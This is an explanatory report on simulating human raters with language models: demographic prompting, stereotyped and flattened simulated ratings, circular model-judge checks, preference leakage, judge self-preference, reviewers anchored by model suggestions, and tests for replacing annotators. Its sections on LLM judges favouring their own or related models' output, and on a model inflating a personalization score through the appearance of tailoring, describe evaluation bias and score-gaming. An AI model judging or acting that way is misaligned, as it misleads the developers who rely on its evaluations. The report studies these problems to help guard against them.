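Guessing raters' identities more accurately would distort the data less but expose more people. A developer can limit both harms by recording what a rater needs instead of the rater's identity, and by storing that record separately from the rater's ID. For example, "wants plain words" is still a guess, but a chatbot can act on it, and it doesn't record where the rater comes from.

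## Stereotypes in predicting ratings from an identity

A developer who has labeled the tenancy rater a second-language reader can then prompt a model to choose between new pairs of answers as a second-language reader would. This is demographic prompting, or telling a model a person's age, sex, race, education or similar traits and asking it to answer as that person. The label may come from a form the rater filled in or from a guess. Even a correct label can produce stereotyped ratings, because the model may attribute views to the group that its members don't hold.

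The method comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues showed that a language model could reproduce broad patterns in Americans' political attitudes when given the characteristics of real survey respondents. Researchers came to call these simulated respondents "silicon samples" and hoped they would make surveys faster and cheaper. Companies now sell them, and some results look good. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a method that reproduced shoppers' rankings of personal-care products with about 90% of the consistency that people show between two surveys.

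A model can rank products or estimate a national average correctly while being wrong about most individuals. To simulate ratings by second-language readers, it also has to reproduce how they differ from other people and how much they differ from one another.

### How much an identity predicts

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the importance of identity with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

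$$\eta^2 = \frac{B}{B+W}$$

Here B is the variation between the groups' average answers and W is the variation among people within the same group. η² ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer.

Chen and colleagues calculated η² for real respondents and for four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta, that were given the respondents' demographic details. The questions came from the General Social Survey of Americans and the World Values Survey, which had respondents in 63 countries. Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the shares were about 10% among people and 60–69% in the models. The models exaggerated the differences between groups for nearly every combination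 of question and group, and the most capable models did so at least as much as the smallest.

Real political differences over banks were modest. The share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in them ranged from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Anyone who saw only the simulated answers would conclude that Americans are sharply divided over banks.

The models did not make up for this by predicting individuals well. A lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among people with the same demographics was right 58.9% of the time on the American questions, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when they had to give a single answer. The comparison favors the table because Chen and colleagues built it from real answers to the same questions,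 which a developer simulating ratings of new chatbot responses would not have. Still, a model that loses to the table adds no knowledge about individuals beyond what their demographics already imply.

Demographic labels are also weak predictors of ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) assembled five datasets that include each annotator's gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini note in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) that demographic labels predicted people's ratings less well than their past ratings did. This agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' findings on value profiles for most of their datasets.

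### What a profile does to a judge

Occhipinti and colleagues used three of the five datasets to test whether a profile moves a model's ratings towards those of the group it names. In these datasets, 971 annotators had rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of workplace emails on a five-point scale. The researchers gave the same texts to 23 open-weight models, with and without a demographic profile, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each point on the scale. They compared these probabilities, p, with the shares of the group's annotators who chose each point, q:

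$$s = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

The outer sum is the distance that probability would have to move along the scale to match the group. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and being off by one whole step lowers the score by 0.25.

Comparing only average ratings would have hidden some errors. Four men and four women rated a comment about laws that tell women what to do with their bodies, and the two groups' averages were identical. The men all chose the second or third point on the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When the profile described a woman, Llama 70B assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen, so its prediction understated how much the women disagreed.

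Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, adding a profile improved the match with every group on average. In instruction-tuned models, which developers use as chatbots and judges, it improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it for women and for Asian and Black annotators. The match worsened most for Black annotators, by 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it worsened by 0.087 on offensiveness, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

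Profiles also improved the match with annotators who had no more than a high-school education and worsened it for those with graduate degrees. On politeness, no minority profile worsened the match. The results therefore don't divide neatly into majorities that gained and minorities that lost.

These exceptions make more sense given that the profiles mostly raised the models' ratings, whatever the group actually thought. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings. Without a profile, the models' politeness ratings were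 too low, so raising them brought them closer to people's ratings even when the change misrepresented the group.

Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution on a given text may come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues used controls for this to check their group comparisons. Their results are closer to preference training than most of the survey research is, because their raters judged pieces of text.

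### Answers that follow the label

The models in that experiment received only one or two demographic attributes of each annotator. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, studied models that also received some of the person's own answers. They tested eleven open-weight models on two surveys, and three commercial models on one of them. In the first survey, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 1,000 people about economic inequality. In the second, 1,513 Americans answered questions about national identity.

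For each prediction, a model received eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. In one condition, it received only these answers. In another, it also received the respondent's demographic profile, with 15 fields such as age, race, religion and income. In a third, the researchers shuffled the profiles, so each respondent's answers appeared with somebody else's profile.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the predictions reproduced each difference between groups that the survey clearly supported and that was at least five percentage points. On the Pew survey, the typical open-weight model reproduced 22.6% of these differences from earlier answers alone, 41.8% with the right profile, and 11.6% with a shuffled one. The higher share with the right profile does not necessarily mean that the profile helps the model predict each respondent's answers.

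The regrouping test shows that the models did not rely mainly on people's earlier answers. Wang and colleagues took the predictions that the models had made with shuffled profiles and grouped them by the profile in the prompt. If the models had relied mainly on earlier answers, few of the real differences between demographic groups would have appeared, because the researchers had assigned the profiles at random. But 36% of the differences appeared, compared with 12% when the researchers grouped the same predictions by the respondents' real demographics.

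One question was about owning stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Respondents with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own them than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the shuffled predictions, the gap was 51 points between people whose prompts gave these two incomes and 2 points between people who actually had them.

This is label-following, which means answering more from the demographic label in the prompt than from what the individual has said. Some of it is reasonable, because income, for example, predicts who owns shares. A simple statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted to real answers also followed the labels, but it relied more on the person's own answers. It reproduced 27% of the differences when the researchers grouped its shuffled predictions by real demographics. Survey companies often validate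 simulated respondents by checking whether they reproduce known group differences, and a model can pass much of that check using labels alone.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern without shuffling anything. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers correlated with the real participant's answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. They correlated with the answers expected from people with that profile at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the real participants' own answers. So the simulated respondents were more typical of their profiles than the real people were.

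More data about the person may not be enough to prevent this. Digital twins are simulated respondents built from a particular person's records. Suchecki and Florès cite a project with 19 studies in which twins built from detailed data had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they represented. According to Wang and colleagues, twins built from hundreds of a person's answers behaved much like twins built from demographics alone.

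### Reproduced, missed and reversed differences

Even with the right profile, the models in Wang and colleagues' study missed 55% of the real differences between groups. About one in nine of the clear differences they did show were in the wrong direction. The typical model's differences were about a fifth of their real size, while the statistical model's were more than half.

For example, the view that Washington should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality was 20 points less common among Black respondents than among White ones. Seven of the eleven models predicted a gap of no more than five points. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no duty to make sure retired people have enough to live on, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say this.

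The errors depended heavily on the kind of question. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes, such as views on government and the causes of inequality. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, so the survey contained enough information to predict most differences in attitudes. Circumstances may be easier to predict because they follow more closely from income, age and education. The researchers divided the questions by wording after noticing the pattern in comparisons by race, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

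A preference between two chatbot answers is an attitude in this sense, so a model's success at guessing who has a mortgage is weak evidence that it can guess which of two explanations of tenancy law somebody would prefer.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others compression

Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between groups, while Wang and colleagues found that models understate them. Other studies are also divided. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) compared six models with 978 survey respondents and found that the models compressed the diversity of opinion.

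Part of the conflict arises because researchers measure different things. The gap between two groups can be too large (exaggeration) or too small (compression). Separately, the members of one group can look too much alike (flattening). Wang and colleagues use "flattening" for gaps that are too small, which adds to the confusion.

A model can compress the gap between groups and still raise η², if it also flattens the groups enough. Suppose two groups of equal size answer on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.4 and 2.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. The variance is 0.16 between groups and 1.44 within them, so η² is 10%. In a simulation, 80% of each group choose the middle point, while the other 20% choose 4 in the first group and 2 in the second. The averages are now 3.2 and 2.8, which is half as far apart. But the variance within groups has fallen to 0.16 and the variance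 between them to 0.04, so η² has doubled to 20% and identity predicts the simulated answers better than the real ones.

The flattening can be large. Suchecki and Florès's figures imply that real people who shared a profile varied about three times as much as Gemini's simulated people and nearly five times as much as GPT-5-mini's. With the variance of real answers set to 1, the profile explained 0.19 of the variation among real people, 0.62 in Gemini's answers and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini's. Models may also avoid noncommittal answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that models avoided the neutral option on a question about vaccine safety, although people often use such an option to express no opinion. A simulated rater with this habit would seldom use a "no preference" button.

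Chen and colleagues also compared the gaps themselves. With their strongest model, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times its real size on the American questions, so measurement doesn't explain everything. The studies also gave the models different inputs and had them answer in different ways.

| Study | What the model knew | Form of the answer | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
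| Chen and colleagues | Demographics, including politics in the US | One answer, or stated probabilities | Mostly too large |
| Smith | Demographics and earlier answers | One answer | Often too large |
| Wang and colleagues | Demographics without politics, and eight earlier answers | Probabilities | Mostly too small, some reversed |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | One or two demographic attributes | Probabilities | Too large for some groups, reversed for others |

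The gap a model predicts between two groups can depend on whether it reports probabilities or gives one answer per person. Suppose it estimates that 60% of one group and 40% of another would agree with a statement. If it reports these probabilities, the gap is 20 points. If it gives the likelier answer for each simulated person, everyone in the first group agrees and no one in the second does, so the gap is 100 points. With estimates of 75% and 60%, the same method has everyone in both groups agreeing, so a 15-point gap disappears and the opinion looks universal. Drawing answers at random in proportion to the probabilities would avoid these distortions, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one or two options.

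Even so, Chen and colleagues found that identity explained too much with both forms of answer. Pew's simulated respondents also differed too much between groups, even though they had earlier answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the earlier answers from seven of their models, the share of real differences those models reproduced on the Pew survey only fell from 42% to 40%.

The choice of labels may matter more. Chen and colleagues' American profiles included political views and party, but Wang and colleagues' profiles did not. Suchecki and Florès found that the attribute closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate a model's answer. A model would then overuse politics on a question about gender roles, but fail to connect religion with views on retirement income. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied only the labels. There are also exceptions: asked whether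 the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than five points, but Chen and colleagues' strongest model predicted a 74-point difference.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical gap on the Pew survey also varied by model, from about 1% of its real size with the smaller Qwen2.5 model to 85% with the larger Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B shrank the typical gap to about a quarter of its real size on that survey but enlarged it in Chen and colleagues' study, so a developer can't assume that a model's errors will go in the same direction on a new task.

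### When the overall average is a better guess

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on topics from health to crime. The models made both errors, compressing the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerating them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They also erased differences in access to services, so some circumstances are harder to predict than savings and debts.

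Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, which a developer could do only if they already knew that average. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, made a similar comparison with newer models and found a more mixed result. They express a simulation's accuracy as a number of people. A simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error, G, equals that of a poll of r randomly chosen people. If V is the average variance of a single person's answer, then

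$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

A simulation as informative as 15 respondents would typically be off by about 13 percentage points on a question that splits a group 60–40, and one as informative as 163 respondents would be off by about 4.

In Bang and colleagues' study of twenty groups of Americans, using the overall result to predict each group's answers was as accurate as surveying 15 people from that group. Eleven GPT and Claude models without access to any real answers were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 27 people, so the best of them beat the overall result. But the groups included parties, ideologies and 2024 voters, and most of the questions were political. An overall average describes Republicans or Democrats poorly on such questions. For men and women, whose views were close to the average, the overall result was as accurate as surveying 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model.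 Ratto's groups were defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and not by the political divisions where a simulation can improve most on the average.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 163 when its prompt included the real overall result, up from 27 without it. Adding its original estimate of the gap between a group and the public to the real result raised its score to 116. Much of its error was in the general level of opinion, and its estimates of the gaps were more useful than its estimates for the groups themselves. This strongly supports simulation, but it depends on knowing what a real population thinks.

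### What the simulations get right

Simulated population averages are sometimes close to the real ones even without such help. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the distribution of simulated answers to the American questions nearly matched the real one. But Wang and colleagues' open-weight models were 22 to 51 percentage points away from the real distributions when they were given only earlier answers, and profiles made little difference. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes a project that simulated three recent Pew questionnaires, with an average error of about 12 points across nearly 300 questions.

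Income is the clearest success among the group labels. In Wang and colleagues' study, the simulated gaps between household income groups were 71% as large as the real ones, and of the gaps that showed clearly in the models' answers, fewer than one in ten pointed the wrong way. A simulation could be useful for guessing which customers have student loans, for example.

A person's earlier answers help predict their other answers, and demographics then add little. Once Wang and colleagues' models had eight earlier answers, the correct demographic profile reduced the typical model's error on individual answers by only 3% on one survey and 1% on the other. If the record already includes several ratings by the same person, a developer has little reason to add a guess about that person's race or religion.

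### Ratings simulated from a guessed identity

All of these studies used self-reported identities, except for the shuffled profiles. Guessing a rater's identity adds another source of error. Label-following makes that error worse, because the model will tend to answer as the person described in the prompt would, even when the rater's own choices suggest a different identity.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often a guess about a rater must be right to improve predictions. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the right profile lowered the squared error of the predicted probabilities for individual answers by 4.5 points on their scale, and a shuffled profile raised it by 3.6. If every profile were either entirely right or shuffled, using them would lower the average error only when more than about 44% were right. The threshold is 39% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 14% for GPT-4.1. These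 figures are only indicative, because a bad guess differs from a shuffled profile and the profiles had 15 fields instead of one. But in the earlier example with 1,000 raters, only 18% of those who picked the short tenancy answer were second-language readers, so labeling them all as such would be right less often than the thresholds for GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 require.

Suppose real second-language readers prefer the short answer 60% of the time, but simulated ones choose it 95% of the time. A reward model trained on the simulated choices will learn a much stronger preference than the real one. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, and a 95–5 split to a difference of about 3. Only 5% of the simulated choices favor the full page, compared with 40% of the real ones, even though the guess about what most of the group prefers was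 correct.

Generating more ratings won't restore the differences among real people who share a profile. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated simulated answers for the same profile added only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. By Bang and colleagues' measure, even the best model's unaided estimate for a group was only as informative as answers from 27 people, so 1,000 simulated choices in a training set may provide far less evidence than choices from 1,000 real raters. The figure of 27 comes from opinion polls, and preferences between chatbot answers could be easier or harder to simulate.

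Developers have the most reason to simulate a group when few of their raters belong to it. The simulations were least accurate for several such groups. Ratto found this for disadvantaged people, and Occhipinti and colleagues found it when they used a profile to instruct a model to rate offensive comments as a Black woman.

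## Checks that depend on the model being checked

Researchers found the errors in simulated ratings by comparing them with real people's answers. A developer with an old anonymous dataset has no such answers, so the easiest way to check a guess about a rater is to ask a model whether it seems right. This check is circular if the same model wrote the guess, or if it makes the same errors as the model that did.

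### When a model's approval is evidence

Approval supports a guess only if the judge would have been less likely to approve it had it been false. Suppose 60% of a model's guesses about raters are true, and a judge approves 90% of the true guesses and 20% of the false ones. The probability that an approved guess is true is then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87$$

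Now suppose the judge has learned the same associations as the model that wrote the guesses. It still approves 90% of the true guesses, but it also approves 85% of the false ones, because the associations that produced them also make the judge likely to approve them. Approval then raises the probability that a guess is true only from 60% to 61%.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, so circularity is a matter of degree. If three judges with the 20% error rate make mistakes independently and all approve, the probability rises to 99%. If the three are copies of the judge with the 85% error rate and always give the same verdict, their approval leaves the probability at 61%.

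Models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic grader. The study could not separate shared training from other explanations, such as unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

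Comparing models' verdicts can't show how much of their agreement is shared error, because unanimous approval looks the same whether the models are all right or all wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a result by Afrin and Shihab that scores alone don't identify an error common to all the evaluators. That paper looks for signs of shared error in the models' internal activity, but a developer who wants to know about raters can also get information from raters.

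### Counting one rating twice

The simplest circle needs only one model and one rating. The developer counts the click that prompted a guess as confirmation of it.

In the earlier calculation with three hypotheses, one short choice lowered the probability that the rater was careless from 20% to 14%. Counting that choice again as confirmation would lower it to 9%, even though the rater chose only once. A persona accuracy score counts evidence twice in the same way whenever the judge scores the persona on the pair used to generate it.

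Independent evidence for a hypothesis about a rater would be another choice by the same rater that was not in the model's input when it generated the hypothesis. Ideally, that choice would be between a pair of responses for which rival hypotheses predict different choices. The developer can also test the hypothesis on other people's choices. If "prefers clear answers" predicts a stranger's choices as well as the rater's own, it contains nothing specific to the rater.

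### Judges related to the model that wrote the data

New choices don't help if a model related to the one being checked decides which choice is better. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

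If W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, the leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. If Gemini favors its own student equally, the score is 20%.

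With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen students. A score of zero means only that the two judges gave the same win rates, which could happen if neither was biased or if both had the same preferences.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

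| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage also depended on the training method. The 23.6% score came from students trained to imitate the generator's answers. The score fell to 5.2% when students were trained through DPO on the generator's choices between two existing responses. By this measure, simulated ratings pass on less of the judge's preferences than simulated answers do. But leakage grew with the proportion of synthetic data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

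The judges did no better than about chance at recognizing their own students' answers. But the answers carried traces of their source, since a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to reward familiar style without identifying where it came from.

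Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on subjective questions, which is a problem for anyone judging guesses about a rater's motives. Warning the judge in its prompt didn't help. On pairs that people had labeled, a measure of bias towards GPT-4's students was 18.3 with the warning and 17.8 without it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

These experiments tested answers rather than descriptions of raters, but a developer would still have reason to worry if one model wrote the personas and a closely related model judged how well the resulting chatbot served them.

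### Judges that favor their own output

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLM judges can recognize their own text and prefer it. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model.

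*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models, but still found it in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Familiar wording doesn't seem to explain all of this bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the outputs most predictable to each judge, using a ratio that equals 1 when there is no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions.

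In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so no judge could favor its own prose. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told which model had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had made it.

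A developer should hide from the judge which model wrote a hypothesis about a rater, and preferably use a judge from another company. But neither precaution removes an association that the judge and the model that wrote the hypothesis have both learned. If both associate short answers with second-language readers, the judge will still approve a guess that a rater who prefers short answers is reading in a second language. Raters can provide independent evidence by describing themselves or by rating the answers that the guess led to.

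### A benchmark in which stereotypes earn nothing

A benchmark can share a model's stereotypes too. Suppose its designers have a model invent users, including an anxious one who wants gentle answers. A chatbot that is gentle with every anxious person will score well, whether or not real anxious people like gentle answers.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, prevent this by assigning tastes at random. Their simulated users differ in ten attributes, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or verbose, which show only in how they phrase their questions. A hidden table C links these attributes to ten qualities of a response, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. If the vector a_u describes user u, the user's preferences and the reward for a response y are

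$$p_u = C\,a_u, \qquad r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y)$$

where J_j(y) is an LLM judge's score for how strongly the response shows quality j. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers, and in the next they may want the opposite.

Each entry in C is as likely to be positive as negative, so an answer written without regard to the user earns zero on average, however biased the judge is. If the judge gives every long answer 3 extra points for being elaborate, half the runs add those points and half subtract them. A chatbot that applies a fixed stereotype to each kind of user also averages zero, because the stereotype is unrelated to the randomly drawn table. To score above zero, a method has to learn the current table from the simulated users' feedback on other responses and then recognize the new user's attributes.

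Spohn and colleagues also showed that an ordinary judge can easily mistake the appearance of personalization for actual personalization. They told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. Its personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its general quality score fell. When the judge had a description of a user to compare against, the personalization score still more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78. On a version of the randomized score with a neutral point of 5.5, the same instruction changed the result only from 5.52 to 5.42.

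Personalization methods could still infer something about users' preferences under these conditions. The best method used a small classifier to guess one style preference from a user's earlier messages, and it won 1.79 comparisons against the unpersonalized model for every one it lost. With four earlier conversations instead of two, the ratio of wins to losses rose to 2.21. When the user's true preference was supplied instead of guessed, the ratio was 2.88.

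APM tests whether a method can learn a link from data. It doesn't test whether the link holds among people, so a developer would need ratings from anxious people to find out whether they want gentle answers. The same model rewrote the prompts in each user's style and judged the answers, so errors in how it understands "anxious" could affect both. A good score also doesn't guarantee fair treatment elsewhere. With the larger Qwen model, the best method lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on a test of age bias, although part of that could be a general loss of ability.

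### What simulated users missed

Ratings from real users can contradict a favorable automatic evaluation. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur and colleagues built a "deep research" tool that searches scientific papers and writes a report on a user's question. It infers a profile of the user from papers they select, then proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a particular method.

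They first tested the tool with simulated users and a Gemini judge. The judge rated 97.1% of the statements in another Gemini model's profiles as consistent with the papers they cited, the best result of the four models compared. When given information about the simulated user, the judge also chose tailored proposals over generic ones more than 91% of the time. But the five real users in an early trial liked both kinds about equally.

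The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the tool. These users were satisfied with 73% of what they reviewed, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. Some profiles applied a point from one paper to all of a person's work. Others presented a habit of the whole field, such as listing a paper's contributions, as a personal trait. The same error can occur in a persona that describes someone as liking clear answers.

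Balepur and colleagues next tested whether LLM judges could have caught these errors if told what to look for. They gave four judges the user's context, a definition of each error and six examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always predicting "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that. The researchers acknowledge that a different prompt or a specially trained judge might do better. Their evidence also comes from one tool and one profession.

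One profile of a simulated user included "a potential non-native English writing background", inferred from awkward phrasing. The main accuracy measure checked whether a statement contradicted the cited papers. Awkward sentences in those papers would not contradict this inference, but only the author could say whether it was true.

Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference included a study with real users. Seventeen of the 31 relied on LLM judges, and only ten of those checked the judges' reliability.

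### Reviewers who have already seen the guess

Having a person approve each guess may not solve the problem, because the guess can influence the reviewer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence with 410 crowdworkers, who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, which used conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, some workers saw only the excerpt and others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

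A majority of five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they didn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the screen displayed the labels. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. They failed attention checks about as often as the others, so carelessness doesn't explain why they chose more of GPT-4's labels.

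The influence also made GPT-4 look better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided workers, so using one to check the other would also have given too favorable a result.

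Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions also drew different conclusions about the speakers. They found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 19 of 200 excerpts, while unaided workers found it in 4. Schroeder and colleagues don't establish which number is closer to what the speakers meant, and a suggestion can remind a worker of a theme they had overlooked. But labels made after seeing GPT-4's suggestions can't serve as an independent test of GPT-4. More experience may not make annotators more independent, since those in *The LLM Effect* (2024) questioned a model's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

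A reviewer who sees "short of time" beside the tenancy pair is in the same position. To keep the check independent, the reviewer should write down an explanation before seeing the model's. The developer could also mix in guesses written about other raters. If reviewers accept those as often as the matching ones, their approval doesn't depend on whom the guess describes.

### Tests for replacing human annotators

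Even with unaided people, a developer needs a rule for deciding when a model agrees with them well enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person j in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people. Let ρ^f be the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as person j does, and ρ^h the share on which person j does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats person j if the data reject

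$$H_{0j}: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests, the model may replace the human annotators if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, MT-Bench is the most similar to ordinary preference pairs, but it has only three experts and 120 items, so a good model could have failed for lack of data.

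This test requires the same people to rate every item, which they seldom do in preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's and measures whether agreement falls. A model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly less than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, models passed in 35% of cases with the default prompt and 47% with the best one.

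Passing means little if people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers combined everyone's ratings, but three of them failed when the researchers used only Latinx raters' ratings.

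Both tests are designed to check whether a model preserves what annotators have in common. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge for their test always predicts the majority's answer. Such a judge would predict the tenancy answer most people prefer, but wouldn't explain why a particular person preferred it. Omar and colleagues warn that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

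Good agreement on individual items doesn't ensure sound conclusions either. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labeling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. For about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with small ones, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions caused by choices such as the model and prompt, whether intentional or not.

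Someone who wanted a false result could easily produce one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. So a developer who tried several models and prompts to learn whether second-language readers prefer short answers could probably find a combination that indicated they do, even if they don't.

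The risk was unrelated to how well the human annotators agreed, and the model's accuracy explained little of it. Using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Newer models may do better than the best ones in that study, but a developer would have to show this for the task in question.

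### Agreement with readers and agreement with raters

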